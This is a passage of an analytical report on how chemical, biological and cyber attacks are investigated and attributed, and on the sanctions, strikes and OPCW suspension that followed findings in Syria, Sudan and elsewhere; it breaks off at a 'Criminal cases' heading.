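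Even clear signs of genetic engineering would not prove that a weapon was used because, as Jakob and colleagues point out, a modified germ could have escaped from legitimate research. Investigators would have to rely on indirect signs, such as an outbreak in the wrong season, a disease far from its usual range or an unusual pattern of ages among the victims. A map of the victims provided the decisive evidence at Sverdlovsk, but the investigators who made it were working more than a decade after the outbreak and needed the help of a new government.

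People who breathe sarin can collapse within minutes, while an infection from a biological weapon may take days or weeks to cause symptoms. By then the victims may have travelled, and any device that spread the germs may be gone. Doctors will normally treat the first cases as an ordinary illness and may not keep the samples an investigator would want. Health officials or the police may already be running their own inquiries when a UN team arrives.

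The institutions for investigating biological attacks are also weaker than those for chemical ones. Biological weapons have no counterpart to the OPCW, and nobody has used the Secretary-General's Mechanism to investigate a biological attack. Experts rehearsed a full investigation in Berlin in 2022, but an exercise cannot reproduce months of argument with a government that does not want them in the country. The Mechanism also covers only the use of a weapon, so a state cannot invoke it to investigate a suspected secret laboratory.

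Members of the Biological Weapons Convention can take a complaint to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block an investigation. They can also call a consultative meeting, as Cuba did in 1997 when it accused the United States of spreading a crop pest, and as Russia did in 2022 over laboratories in Ukraine. Neither meeting reached a conclusion, because the accuser and the accused would both have had to agree on it. Members are also supposed to submit annual declarations about their high-risk research, which could help others spot something unusual. A record 111 members (59 per cent) did so in 2024, but nobody systematically checks the declarations.

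From 2020 to 2022 Russia proposed a review of the Mechanism's guidelines, arguing that they were out of date. The UN's disarmament committee rejected the idea each year, with 64 to 67 countries against and about 30 in favour. Some opponents thought Russia's real purpose was to undermine trust in the Mechanism. The biology in the original guidelines was indeed old, although UN experts had updated the technical appendices in 2007.

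Newer laboratory methods can identify a germ faster and reveal more about its origin, but their results may be harder to defend in a political dispute. Specialists at workshops run by the Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland have warned against relying on automated tests whose workings outsiders cannot examine. An accused government would have strong reason to challenge such a result, and investigators would have to show how the test produced it. The laboratories are now building a shared library of reference genomes so that teams can compare a suspect germ with the same known strains.

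## Identifying who was responsible

The inspectors who proved that rockets had carried sarin to Ghouta in 2013 had no authority to say who had fired them, but their evidence pointed to the Syrian army. They worked out some of the rockets' flight paths, and the dimensions they recorded suggested an adapted 330-millimetre artillery rocket. Analysts believed that the Syrian army had such rockets and the opposition did not, according to the Stimson Center. The United States and France blamed the Syrian government, while Syria and Russia blamed the rebels.

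In 2014, witnesses to chlorine attacks in Syria described helicopters dropping barrels. The United States pointed out that only the government had helicopters, while Russia maintained that the helicopters had been flying in the area by coincidence. The OPCW's fact-finders could not settle the argument because they had no mandate to assign blame.

### Why fact-finding stopped short of blame

Inspectors need the consent of whoever controls the site, and a government is more likely to admit them if they will report only on the chemical, not on who used it. Rival powers can also accept a finding more easily if it names no culprit. In September 2013 Russia supported the removal of Syria's chemical weapons while still blaming rebels for the attack on Ghouta. If the UN inspectors had named the Syrian army, Russia would probably have had to reject their report or abandon its ally, and the disarmament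 plan might have failed.

No chemical weapons inspectorate had the job of assigning blame. However, the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on investigating alleged use require inspectors to report any information that might help identify a weapon's origin. Supporters of attribution later relied on this clause, but it only partly supports their case, because the army that used a weapon may have captured or bought it.

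### The Joint Investigative Mechanism

On 7 August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria "to the greatest extent feasible". UNODA (2020) calls this mandate unique among UN and OPCW investigations of chemical weapons. A three-member panel led the Mechanism, which had a staff of 23.

The Mechanism could investigate only cases in which the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission had found chemical use at least likely. This excluded Ghouta, the deadliest attack of the war, because a UN team had investigated it before the Fact-Finding Mission existed. The Mechanism first investigated attacks at seven places. By October 2016 it had blamed the Syrian government for chlorine attacks at three of them and Islamic State for a mustard gas attack at a fourth, the northern town of Marea. It could not reach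 a firm conclusion about the other three.

One of the chlorine attacks hit the village of Talmenes on 21 April 2014. The Mechanism blamed the government 856 days later, on 24 August 2016, but it had not existed for the first 473 of those days. The UN Human Rights Council had set up a separate commission of inquiry in 2011 to look into abuses in Syria. That commission had already reported in August 2014 that there were reasonable grounds to believe government helicopters had dropped the chlorine.

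In its last report, dated 26 October 2017, the Mechanism held Islamic State responsible for using mustard gas at Umm Hawsh and the Syrian government responsible for using sarin at Khan Shaykhun. Russia had already vetoed an extension of the Mechanism's mandate on 24 October, and it vetoed two more drafts on 16 and 17 November. The fact sheet *OPCW – UN Joint Investigative Mechanism* (2018) records only that the Security Council "could not agree upon an extension".

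Russia said in October that it wanted to read the report before deciding. Afterwards it objected that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had taken no samples at the Shayrat air base. These gaps in the evidence would have justified asking the Mechanism to do more work, but the vetoes closed it down.

### The OPCW's own team

Britain and its allies then took the matter to the conference of CWC member states, where no country has a veto. On 27 June 2018 the conference voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Arab News' *Syrian air force behind chemical attacks, investigation team finds* reported that Russia and Syria opposed the move. Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame.

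By then the Mechanism had been closed for 222 days, during which the chlorine attacks on Saraqib and Douma took place. The OPCW took another year to recruit and organise its Investigation and Identification Team, finishing in June 2019, according to the OPCW's *IIT Coordinator's Remarks* (2020). The team has published five reports.

| Place | Attack | Report | Days | Agent | Named as responsible |
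| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ltamenah | 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | 8 April 2020 | 1,111 from the first attack | Sarin, chlorine | Syrian air force |
| Saraqib | 4 February 2018 | 12 April 2021 | 1,163 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| Douma | 7 April 2018 | 27 January 2023 | 1,756 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |
| Marea | 1 September 2015 | 22 February 2024 | 3,096 | Mustard gas | Islamic State |
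| Kafr Zeita | 1 October 2016 | 21 January 2026 | 3,399 | Chlorine | Syrian air force |

The intervals grew from three years to more than nine, partly because the team later investigated older attacks. The figures below show how long each stage of each interval lasted, in calendar months.

| Place | Attack to fact-finding report | Fact-finding report to start of team's work | Start of team's work to its report | Total |
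| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ltamenah | 15 | 12 | 10 | 37 |
| Saraqib | 3 | 23 | 12 | 38 |
| Douma | 11 | 22 | 24 | 57 |
| Marea | 76 | 12 | 13 | 101 |
| Kafr Zeita | 63 | 26 | 22 | 111 |
| All five | 168 | 95 | 81 | 344 |

The team spent 81 of the 344 months investigating, less than a quarter. Another 95 months passed between the fact-finding reports and the start of the team's investigations. For about 28 of these, the team did not yet exist or was still recruiting (12 months for Ltamenah, 13 for Saraqib and 3 for Douma). The cases spent the other 67 months waiting because the team was small and took them up one after another.

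Fact-finding accounts for almost half of the total, mostly at Marea and Kafr Zeita. The OPCW's fact-finding report on Marea is dated 24 January 2022, more than six years after the attack (OPCW, 2022). Its report on Kafr Zeita followed a week later (OPCW, 2022). A permanent attribution team could not have started earlier on either case, because it had to wait for those findings.

Two sarin attacks from the same fortnight give a better idea of how much the missing mandate delayed attribution. The Mechanism blamed Syria for the Khan Shaykhun attack after 205 days. The first attack on nearby Ltamenah, on 24 March, came 11 days before the one on Khan Shaykhun, but attributing it took 1,111 days. The missing mandate explains only some of the difference, because Khan Shaykhun was international news within hours, whereas fact-finders heard about the Ltamenah attack only when they went to investigate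 Khan Shaykhun.

### Linking a weapon to its user

Impurities in sarin can show how it was made. Syria made sarin by mixing a precursor called DF with alcohol shortly before use, and its way of producing DF left unusual impurities. The Joint Investigative Mechanism found the same impurities in samples from Khan Shaykhun and in DF from Syria's declared stockpile. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks* reports that the OPCW team found a similar link at Ltamenah. Sarin made from stolen Syrian DF would also contain these impurities, so investigators needed evidence of how the sarin arrived as well.

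For Ltamenah, that evidence began with six pieces of metal from a crater. The OPCW (2020) consulted munitions specialists, who linked two of the pieces, including a thick, heavy cone, to a possible chemical weapon. The team concluded that an M4000 aerial bomb had hit the town. But the fact-finders had received the pieces 332 days after the attack, so they could not prove much on the pieces alone.

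Flight data narrowed the list of suspects. Volunteer aircraft spotters in opposition areas listened to pilots' radio traffic and warned residents of air raids. Their records and other sources showed a Syrian Su-22 jet leaving Shayrat between 5.30 and 5.45 on the morning of 24 March 2017, and the bomb fell at about 6.00. Only the Syrian air force flew Su-22s in that area. The US-led coalition had no aircraft nearby that day.

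The spotters were on one side of the war, so their reports needed corroboration. Satellite images confirmed that the base had Su-22s, and witnesses saw or heard the aircraft. But observers counted at least 221 sorties from Shayrat that month, so rebels who wanted to stage an attack would not have had to wait long for a jet to pass. Even with this corroboration, the flight data are good evidence that no other air force was responsible but weaker evidence that the attack was not staged.

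The team considered at length whether the incident had been staged. It acknowledged that someone who used the right amount of explosive and knew the soil could have made a similar crater, and that armed groups might have wanted to frame the government. It asked Syria for anything that suggested staging and received nothing. It also had information that senior officers had passed on orders on 21 March to prepare chemical weapons for the defence of Hama, but outsiders cannot check this because the team did not identify its sources.

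Chlorine gives investigators less evidence, because it is an ordinary industrial chemical and its origin reveals little about who used it. So at Kafr Zeita they studied the metal cylinder, measuring chloride in the rust inside it, looking for traces of reactive chlorine in the paint and examining the loss of zinc from the brass valve. They also used witness statements, computer models and documents to reconstruct its fall. According to the OPCW (2026), a helicopter from Hama air base dropped the cylinder near a cave system in the evening, injuring 35 people whom the team could name. The helicopter operated under the Tiger Forces, a Syrian army formation that the team had also linked to the attack on Saraqib.

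The OPCW had stored the Kafr Zeita cylinder since April 2017, but its attribution team did not open the case until March 2024. Assad fell during the investigation, and the team could for the first time enter Syria and obtain official documents. It had worked on its four earlier cases from outside the country. Global Issues' *'Reasonable grounds' to believe Syrian military helicopter deployed chemical weapon*, a UN News report on Saraqib, reports that the Syrian authorities gave the team none of the information it requested.

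When there is no aircraft to trace, front lines can help identify the attacker, as they did in Marea. At least six artillery shells there leaked a black liquid that smelled of garlic, and at least 11 people had symptoms of mustard gas exposure. The OPCW (2024) estimated the guns' range, compared it with maps of the front and concluded that the shells had come from territory held by Islamic State. It also read the group's letters, receipts and orders, and compared the mustard gas with samples from other attacks in Syria and Iraq.

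The team also concluded that only Islamic State had the means, motive and ability to carry out the attack. That conclusion depends on how well the investigators knew what weapons everyone else had, and Syria still had undeclared chemical munitions in 2015. The artillery evidence is more convincing because it does not depend on that knowledge.

### Reasonable grounds to believe

The team names a perpetrator when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the person or group was involved. In 2020 it defined this standard as requiring a sufficient and reliable body of information, consistent with other information, that would lead an ordinarily prudent person to that belief. UN commissions of inquiry use the same test.

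Judges at the International Criminal Court need reasonable grounds to issue an arrest warrant, "substantial grounds" to send a case to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The OPCW team's conclusions therefore correspond to the arrest-warrant stage. The team cannot convict anyone, and member states, not the team, formally decide whether a state has broken the CWC.

In the Ltamenah report, the team described its conclusions as the only ones it could reasonably draw from all the information, which is a stronger claim than the low threshold requires. The team believed that attacks of this kind needed approval from the highest levels of the armed forces, but it declined to name the people who gave the orders because its evidence on the chain of command was not good enough.

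A standard of proof does not help an outside reader much when the evidence is confidential. The OPCW blacks out the names of officers and many sources, which protects witnesses and possible prosecutions but leaves a sceptic having to trust the team's judgement of its sources.

The team's mandate covers only Syria, but the 2018 decision also allows the OPCW to help other members identify perpetrators if they are investigating a chemical attack on their own territory and ask for help. Ukraine asked for further assistance in July 2025, and the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* supported its request for help in identifying perpetrators. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) reported only that discussions with Ukraine were continuing. Russia had also submitted a request about alleged attacks in Ukraine,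 and the OPCW was still exchanging questions and answers with Moscow.

### Salisbury

Governments can reach their own conclusions much faster. On 4 March 2018 passers-by found Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, unconscious on a bench in Salisbury, England, with his daughter Yulia beside him. Both survived, as did a police officer who fell ill after going to Skripal's house.

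| Date in 2018 | Step | Days since attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 March | The Skripals collapse | 0 |
| 12 March | Britain identifies a Novichok nerve agent and calls Russian responsibility "highly likely" | 8 |
| 14 March | Britain holds Russia culpable and expels 23 diplomats | 10 |
| 26 March | The United States and many other countries announce expulsions | 22 |
| 12 April | The OPCW confirms Britain's identification of the chemical | 39 |
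| 5 September | British prosecutors announce charges against two Russians | 185 |

Britain had the patients and the site, so it did not need anyone's permission to take samples, and its military laboratory at Porton Down was a few miles away. Prime Minister Theresa May gave Moscow until the end of 13 March to say whether it had attacked Skripal or had lost control of its nerve agent. Russia denied involvement and gave no explanation that Britain accepted.

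May based her case partly on the identification of the agent as a Novichok, a family of agents the Soviet Union had developed. She also argued that Russia could still make them, had a record of state-sponsored killings and regarded some defectors as legitimate targets. These were good reasons to suspect Russia, but Foreign Secretary Boris Johnson went further and suggested that Porton Down had confirmed a Russian source. On 3 April the laboratory's chief executive, Gary Aitkenhead, said his scientists had identified the agent but had not established where it was made. The Foreign Office had meanwhile deleted a tweet containing the same error.

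More than 25 countries and NATO had expelled about 150 Russian officials by early April, before the OPCW had published its results or anyone had identified a suspect. Britain had privately shown allies intelligence. It made some of this public on 13 April, including the claim that Russia had studied how to apply nerve agents to door handles. Police had found the highest concentration of the agent on Skripal's front door.

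Russia proposed a joint investigation, but the OPCW's Executive Council rejected it on 4 April by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions. The many abstentions suggest that Britain had been much more persuasive with its allies than with other countries.

The public evidence became much stronger later in the year. In June, Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, sprayed herself with nerve agent from a discarded perfume bottle, and died on 8 July. Detectives used camera footage and travel records to track two men who had flown in from Moscow, and found traces of Novichok in their London hotel room. May said they were officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The men told Russian television that they had come to see Salisbury Cathedral. Investigators at Bellingcat and its partners soon published their real names. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Vladimir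 Putin must have authorised the operation.

Later evidence has supported Britain's early judgement. In March 2018, however, the public had only a plausible argument and the identification of the chemical, and had to trust the government about the rest.

### Sudan

The United States also made its own finding about chemical weapons use in Sudan, but it had no crime scene or patients of its own and persuaded far fewer governments to act. A civil war between Sudan's army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, began in April 2023. In January 2025 the New York Times, citing four senior American officials, reported that the army had used chemical weapons at least twice. Washington imposed sanctions on the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, that month. According to Arms Control Today's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon*, Washington alleged chemical weapons use without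 publishing evidence.

The US government formally determined on 24 April 2025 that Sudan had used chemical weapons. It announced this in May without specifying the weapon, the exact date or the place, according to Creamer Media's *US to impose sanctions on Sudan after finding government used chemical weapons* (2025). The US dated the use only to 2024, so the determination came between 114 and 479 days afterwards.

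Sanctions took effect on 27 June. The State Department's *Determinations Regarding Use of Chemical Weapons by Sudan* (2025) bars arms sales, government credit and exports of security-sensitive technology. It also formally ends foreign aid, but waives that measure entirely and relaxes some of the others. American law requires a second round of sanctions unless a country meets certain conditions within three months. Sudan did not meet them, and the US government decided on 23 June 2026 to impose more sanctions, about 11 months after the deadline, according to Baker McKenzie's *Additional Sanctions on Sudan* (2026). The new measures included a ban on flights to the United States by state-owned airlines.

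Journalists have supplied most of the public evidence. France 24 investigated two incidents in September 2024 near the al-Jaili oil refinery, north of Khartoum, and traced chlorine to an Indian exporter. Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas* (2025) independently confirmed where videos of the incidents had been filmed. In September 2026 the New York Times and the Washington Post published accounts of a secret programme in which the army made chlorine bombs, tested them in the desert and tried to hide the evidence.

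Harding (2026) reported in *Former investigators have 'every reason to believe' chemical weapons were used* that former inspectors saw a "very strong" circumstantial case over the refinery. The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry* (2026) reported that others thought the leaked files were consistent with a rudimentary weapons programme. They still wanted an OPCW investigation, which could question witnesses and test the cylinders and soil under agreed rules.

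No such investigation has begun. The OPCW's staff cannot start one, and no member state has requested a challenge inspection, although Human Rights Watch called for one in October 2025. Several members have instead asked Sudan for clarification under Article IX of the CWC. In March 2026 the United States' *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (2026) urged Sudan to declare any production facilities and munitions, and warned that Sudan's seat on the Executive Council was in question.

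Sudan denies the allegation and has set up a national committee. In an interim report circulated in July 2026, the committee said it had found no evidence "in the locations examined". The American ambassador replied that domestic mechanisms are no substitute for independent verification (Flatoff, 2026, *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*). Sudan complains that Washington bypassed the OPCW and ignored an invitation to send its own experts.

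On 24 November 2026 the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that nobody had given her staff detailed information about the allegations. She was still waiting for the results of Sudan's national investigation, according to The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026). The same day, the conference of member states elected five countries other than Sudan to represent Africa on the Council from 2027. allAfrica's *Sudan Loses OPCW Council Seat Amid Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026) links Sudan's loss of its seat to international pressure, though these seats also rotate.

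Sudan's state news agency, SUNA, presented Dallafior's remarks as a sign that the accusations lacked proof. Its report, *Aucune preuve documentée à l'appui des accusations contre le pays* (2026), also cites a health ministry survey that found no chemical contamination. Chlorine disperses quickly, so a clean survey long after an alleged attack is weak evidence that no attack took place. Dallafior's complaint is also awkward for the United States, which punished Sudan based on its evidence but, 19 months after its determination, had apparently still not shared that evidence in detail with the body that could test it.

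### NotPetya and SolarWinds

No international body like the OPCW investigates cyberattacks. Private security companies usually publish the technical findings, and governments name the attacker using secret intelligence. Two Russian operations that hid malicious code in routine software updates show how long attribution took before AI models could help intruders.

| Step | NotPetya | SolarWinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
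| First known intrusion | 14 April 2017 | 4 September 2019 |
| Public discovery | 27 June 2017 | 13 December 2020 |
| Formal US attribution | 15 February 2018 | 15 April 2021 |
| Intrusion to discovery | 74 days | 466 days |
| Discovery to attribution | 233 days | 123 days |

NotPetya spread through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used to file taxes. Researchers later found a secret entry point in an update from April 2017. On 27 June the attackers used the program to release software that scrambled data on computers across Ukraine and then around the world. Victims saw a ransom demand but had no working way to recover their files. They included the shipping company Maersk and the drugmaker Merck. The White House later estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

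The intruders at SolarWinds, an American maker of network management software, wanted information and so had reason to stay hidden. About 18,000 customers installed the infected updates, and the intruders then broke into nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. The Justice Department noticed odd traffic from one of its SolarWinds servers in May 2020, but neither its staff nor the outside experts it consulted realised what they had found. In December the security company FireEye uncovered the operation while investigating a theft of its own tools. SolarWinds later found signs that the intruders might have been in its network as early as January 2019, which would add about eight months to the time they went unnoticed.

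Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya on 1 July 2017, four days after the attack. The CIA had reached the same view by November, according to the Washington Post, but Britain and the United States did not publicly accuse the Russian military until February 2018. American agencies called the SolarWinds operation "likely Russian in origin" 23 days after its discovery. During those 23 days, President Donald Trump suggested that China might be responsible. In April 2021 the Biden administration blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, and imposed sanctions the same day.

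Neither formal accusation included enough evidence for outsiders to check it, and Russia denied both. The technical clues were hard to interpret. In January 2021 the Russian security company Kaspersky reported that the SolarWinds code resembled a tool associated with Turla, a group that Western officials connect to a different Russian agency, the FSB. Kaspersky suggested that the developers might have shared code, changed employers or copied the features to mislead investigators. Forgery was a realistic possibility, since the malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics had contained a false clue pointing to North Korean hackers. American prosecutors later charged Russian officers with that attack.

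Governments usually withhold evidence to protect intelligence sources, which can make their accusations less convincing. The FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures 25 days after the attack became known, and many security specialists found its public evidence thin. The New York Times then reported that American intelligence had already been inside North Korean networks. If so, the government had better evidence than its critics realised, but it might have lost that access by disclosing it.

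In 2015 a group of experts from 20 governments, including Russia and the United States, agreed at the UN that accusations of this kind "should be substantiated". Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, argued in 2018 that international law does not oblige a state to publish its evidence. The two positions are compatible if a government can substantiate an accusation privately to allies, but then the accused state and the public cannot examine the evidence.

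In October 2020, 1,210 days after the NotPetya attack, American prosecutors unsealed charges against six GRU officers and published a detailed account of the attack, including how the hackers had broken into M.E.Doc's systems. The charges have not been tested at trial, and Russia is unlikely to hand the officers over. In 2017, researchers at the RAND Corporation proposed an international consortium, independent of governments, to investigate major cyberattacks and publish its evidence. Governments and companies have not created one with that authority.

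## Sanctions, force and prosecution after a finding

An accusation does a violator little harm unless other governments act on it. The American strategist Fred Iklé made this point in "After Detection—What?", a January 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*. Governments were then negotiating a ban on nuclear tests and argued mostly about how to detect secret ones. Iklé thought they were neglecting what would happen after detection. He argued that even near-certain detection will not stop a government from cheating if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

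### Iklé's argument

Iklé's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a RAND Corporation memorandum, sorts the possible consequences of a violation into four kinds. World opinion may turn against the violator. The injured country may change its policy towards the violator, take military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, or take measures that go further.

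According to *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (Roberts, 2001), Iklé did not expect much from public opinion, because the public forgets quickly, or from the injured country, which may not want to endanger other policies over something already done. He thought sanctions would worry a cautious government more than an adventurous one.

Restoring the earlier situation is also a weak deterrent. If a country secretly tests a bomb in breach of a treaty, and its rival finds out and resumes testing too, the cheater is no worse off than if the treaty had never existed. If nobody had noticed, it would have been ahead. Iklé therefore wanted penalties that left the violator worse off, such as a sustained military build-up by its rivals. The countries imposing such penalties would make what he called a "double sacrifice", by spending more on defence and risking a faster arms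 race.

Forty years later, Roberts found that governments had many more treaties, inspectors and types of sanction, but few examples of a violator returning to compliance without a change of regime. He also pointed out that when a treaty has many members, a violation may threaten only the violator's neighbours, which leaves the other members little reason to take on the burden of enforcing it. Iraq's gas attacks on Iran fit this description, since Security Council members named Iraq in 1986 but did not penalise it.

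The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* looks for answers to Iklé's question in four cases, one of which ended fairly well. American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia in 1983, and its location broke a treaty on missile defences. The United States made removing the radar a condition for a new treaty on strategic weapons, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms probably helped as much as the pressure did.

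### The threat of force in 2013

On 20 August 2012 President Barack Obama said that the movement or use of "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons in Syria would change his thinking about military action. The first reported attack came four months later, and the sarin attack on Ghouta came a year and a day after his warning.

Obama's government published its case against Bashar al-Assad on 30 August 2013, nine days after the Ghouta attack. The threat of force was weakening. The British Parliament had voted the previous day against joining a strike, and on 31 August Obama announced that he would ask Congress to approve one. On 9 September Secretary of State John Kerry said Assad could avert an attack by handing over his chemical weapons "without delay". Russia proposed the same thing within hours, and Syria welcomed the proposal the next day. The United States and Russia agreed on a detailed plan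 on 14 September, 24 days after the Ghouta attack, and the Security Council endorsed the timetable on 27 September, 37 days after the attack.

The plan required Syria to join the CWC, declare its weapons, let inspectors in and give up the chemicals. It did not require anyone to prove who had fired the rockets. By day 71 Syria had destroyed or disabled all its declared production and mixing facilities. It then missed several deadlines for shipping the chemicals out, according to the Arms Control Association, though the head of the joint UN-OPCW mission did not think it was stalling. The last declared chemicals left on 23 June 2014, day 306. The OPCW (2026) reports that all the chemicals removed that year have since been destroyed.

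Missiles could not have achieved this, because bombing a store of nerve agent may release it. But nobody was punished for Ghouta. Assad lost most of his chemical weapons and stayed in power, which made the agreement a restorative measure in Iklé's sense, though an incomplete one because he hid some munitions.

Reports of a chlorine attack on the village of Kafr Zita emerged on 11 April 2014, day 233, when about two-thirds of the declared chemicals had left the country. Chlorine is a good example of what Iklé meant by circumventing a reaction. The CWC bans its use as a weapon, but countries need it to purify water, so the disarmament plan let Syria keep its supply.

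In *Nowhere to Hide*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), Schneider and Lütkefend (2019) reviewed 498 reports of chemical attacks in Syria up to 2018 and accepted 336. They attributed about 98 per cent of these to the government and the rest to Islamic State. About 90 per cent of the 336 attacks came after the one on Ghouta.

That last figure makes the agreement look worse than it was, because the period before Ghouta lasted only eight months and the period after it almost 56. The rate was about four attacks a month before and five after, and reporting was patchier in the early months. The agreement seems to have had little effect on how often the government used chemical weapons, but it probably reduced deaths. Chlorine accounted for 89 per cent of the attacks, and medical workers counted 188 people killed directly by it during the war. A local medical office recorded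 1,566 deaths at Ghouta alone, according to The National's *Syria detains Assad-era general over sarin gas attack that killed 1,500* (2026).

### The strikes of 2017 and 2018

On 7 April 2017, three days after the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the Shayrat air base. UN war crimes investigators did not publicly blame the Syrian government until 6 September, 155 days after the attack, according to The World's *Syria has been using chemical weapons for 5 years. Here’s a timeline* (2017). On 7 April 2018, chlorine killed at least 43 people in Douma. The United States, Britain and France struck three sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme on 14 April, the day the OPCW's inspectors reached Damascus.

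A president or prime minister can order a strike based on national intelligence, without showing the evidence to anyone abroad. The main obstacles are domestic opposition and the fear of a wider war. That fear was serious in Syria because Russian forces were stationed there. The legal basis for such a strike is weak. The UN Charter allows force in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and neither applied in Syria. Britain argued in 2018 that a state may also use force to relieve extreme humanitarian suffering, but few other governments accept this.

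The 2017 strike did not end chemical attacks, since the government used chlorine at Saraqib in February 2018 and then at Douma. But the strike may have ended the use of sarin. EA WorldView, a site that follows the Syrian war, argues that the strikes restored deterrence against sarin and that the danger of escalation could be contained. There have been no confirmed sarin attacks since the spring of 2017, which supports the claim about deterrence.

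The effect of the 2018 strikes is less clear. Gizmodo reported in February 2019 that no chemical attacks had been recorded since the strikes, but that the war had also swung heavily in Assad's favour. He had less need of chlorine once the rebels around Damascus surrendered. The United States later concluded that his forces had used chlorine again in Latakia province on 19 May 2019, but it did not launch another strike. GPPi, which eventually counted 349 incidents, still judged that other countries were struggling to curb repeated use.

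Assad could withstand strikes of this size. The day after the chlorine attack, and six days before the missiles arrived, the rebels in Douma agreed to leave, and control of the town was worth more to him than three damaged sites. Schneider and Lütkefend argue that chemical attacks were part of a wider campaign to make life unbearable in opposition areas, and that the United States and others should have targeted the units responsible, starting with the helicopter fleet.

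Destroying the helicopters would have hurt Assad far more, but it would not have stopped every attack. Around Damascus, where 123 of the 336 attacks took place, the army launched about nine in ten from the ground. Destroying the helicopters would also have meant attacking the government's main war effort, with a much greater risk of a clash with Russia.

### Sanctions and the veto

In a resolution of September 2013, the Security Council said that it would impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers binding sanctions and force, if anyone used chemical weapons in Syria. However, those measures needed another vote, and any of the five permanent members could veto them.

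In 2016 the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks. On 28 February 2017 nine of the Security Council's 15 members voted for sanctions on people and organisations linked to the chemical weapons programme, but Russia and China vetoed the draft resolution. The first sarin attack on Ltamenah came 24 days later, and the one on Khan Shaykhun 11 days after that. The veto gave Syrian commanders little reason to fear the UN, though it may not have influenced either attack.

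A powerful ally can also weaken the case for penalties by disputing the facts. Al-Bab reported that three days after the Douma attack, Russia announced that its own specialists had found no trace of chlorine or sarin there. The same day, Russia vetoed an American proposal for a new body to identify those responsible. A War on the Rocks proposal for an AI agreement would have the parties decide in advance what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences will be, but the Syrian case shows that this achieves little if an ally of the violator can block those consequences.

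National governments can impose sanctions without the Council. They freeze a person's assets, refuse entry and forbid their citizens and companies to do business with that person. An official decision based on intelligence or public reports is enough, though the people affected can sometimes challenge it in court. In the European Union (EU), any member state can block a sanctions proposal.

On 12 January 2017, the United States sanctioned Syrian officials for the chlorine attacks for the first time. This was 997 days after the attack on Talmenes, the earliest that the Mechanism had attributed to the government. After the Khan Shaykhun attack, the United States sanctioned 271 employees of Syria's military research centre within 20 days, while the EU took 104 days to sanction 16 officers and scientists.

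These measures probably did little to deter further attacks. An army officer or government chemist with no money abroad and no plans to travel loses almost nothing from them, and Assad's government was already under heavy sanctions for its treatment of protesters. Some penalties would also have come far too late. The Brussels Times reported that in January 2026, after the OPCW's finding on Kafr Zeita, the EU said it was ready to consider further measures. That attack had taken place more than nine years earlier, and Assad had been out of power for over a year.

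### Suspension from the OPCW

Members of the OPCW can take away some of a state's rights within the organisation, though the OPCW cannot fine a country or send troops. Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, explains how they did this to Syria. In April 2020, OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian air force for the 2017 Ltamenah attacks. On 9 July, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved, disclose any remaining chemical weapons and correct its original declaration. The Council reasoned that Syria could not have used chemical weapons in 2017 if it had declared and given up all of them by 2014.

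Syria did none of these things. On 21 April 2021 the conference of member states voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Such a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and no country has a veto. The vote came 1,489 days after the first Ltamenah attack.

Syria lost its vote and its right to stand for the Executive Council or hold office in the OPCW. It could still attend meetings and still had to obey the treaty. No member state had received this penalty before, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

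The suspension did not make Assad's government more cooperative. In February 2022 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the OPCW had been trying for almost ten months to arrange talks in Damascus, but Syria would not give one team member a visa (Global Issues, 2022). The suspension also did not cause the decline in chemical attacks, which came earlier.

Syria regained its rights on 9 July 2026, about 19 months after Assad fell. Under the 2021 decision, the OPCW's Director-General first had to confirm that Syria had done everything required of it. Syria had not, because most of the questions about its declaration were still open, so in November 2025 the members allowed the Executive Council to take account of progress instead. Abdulghany defends this because the new government had opened sites and archives and the remaining obligations still apply. The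 exception weakens the original condition, but keeping the penalty would have given the new government less reason to cooperate.

### Criminal cases

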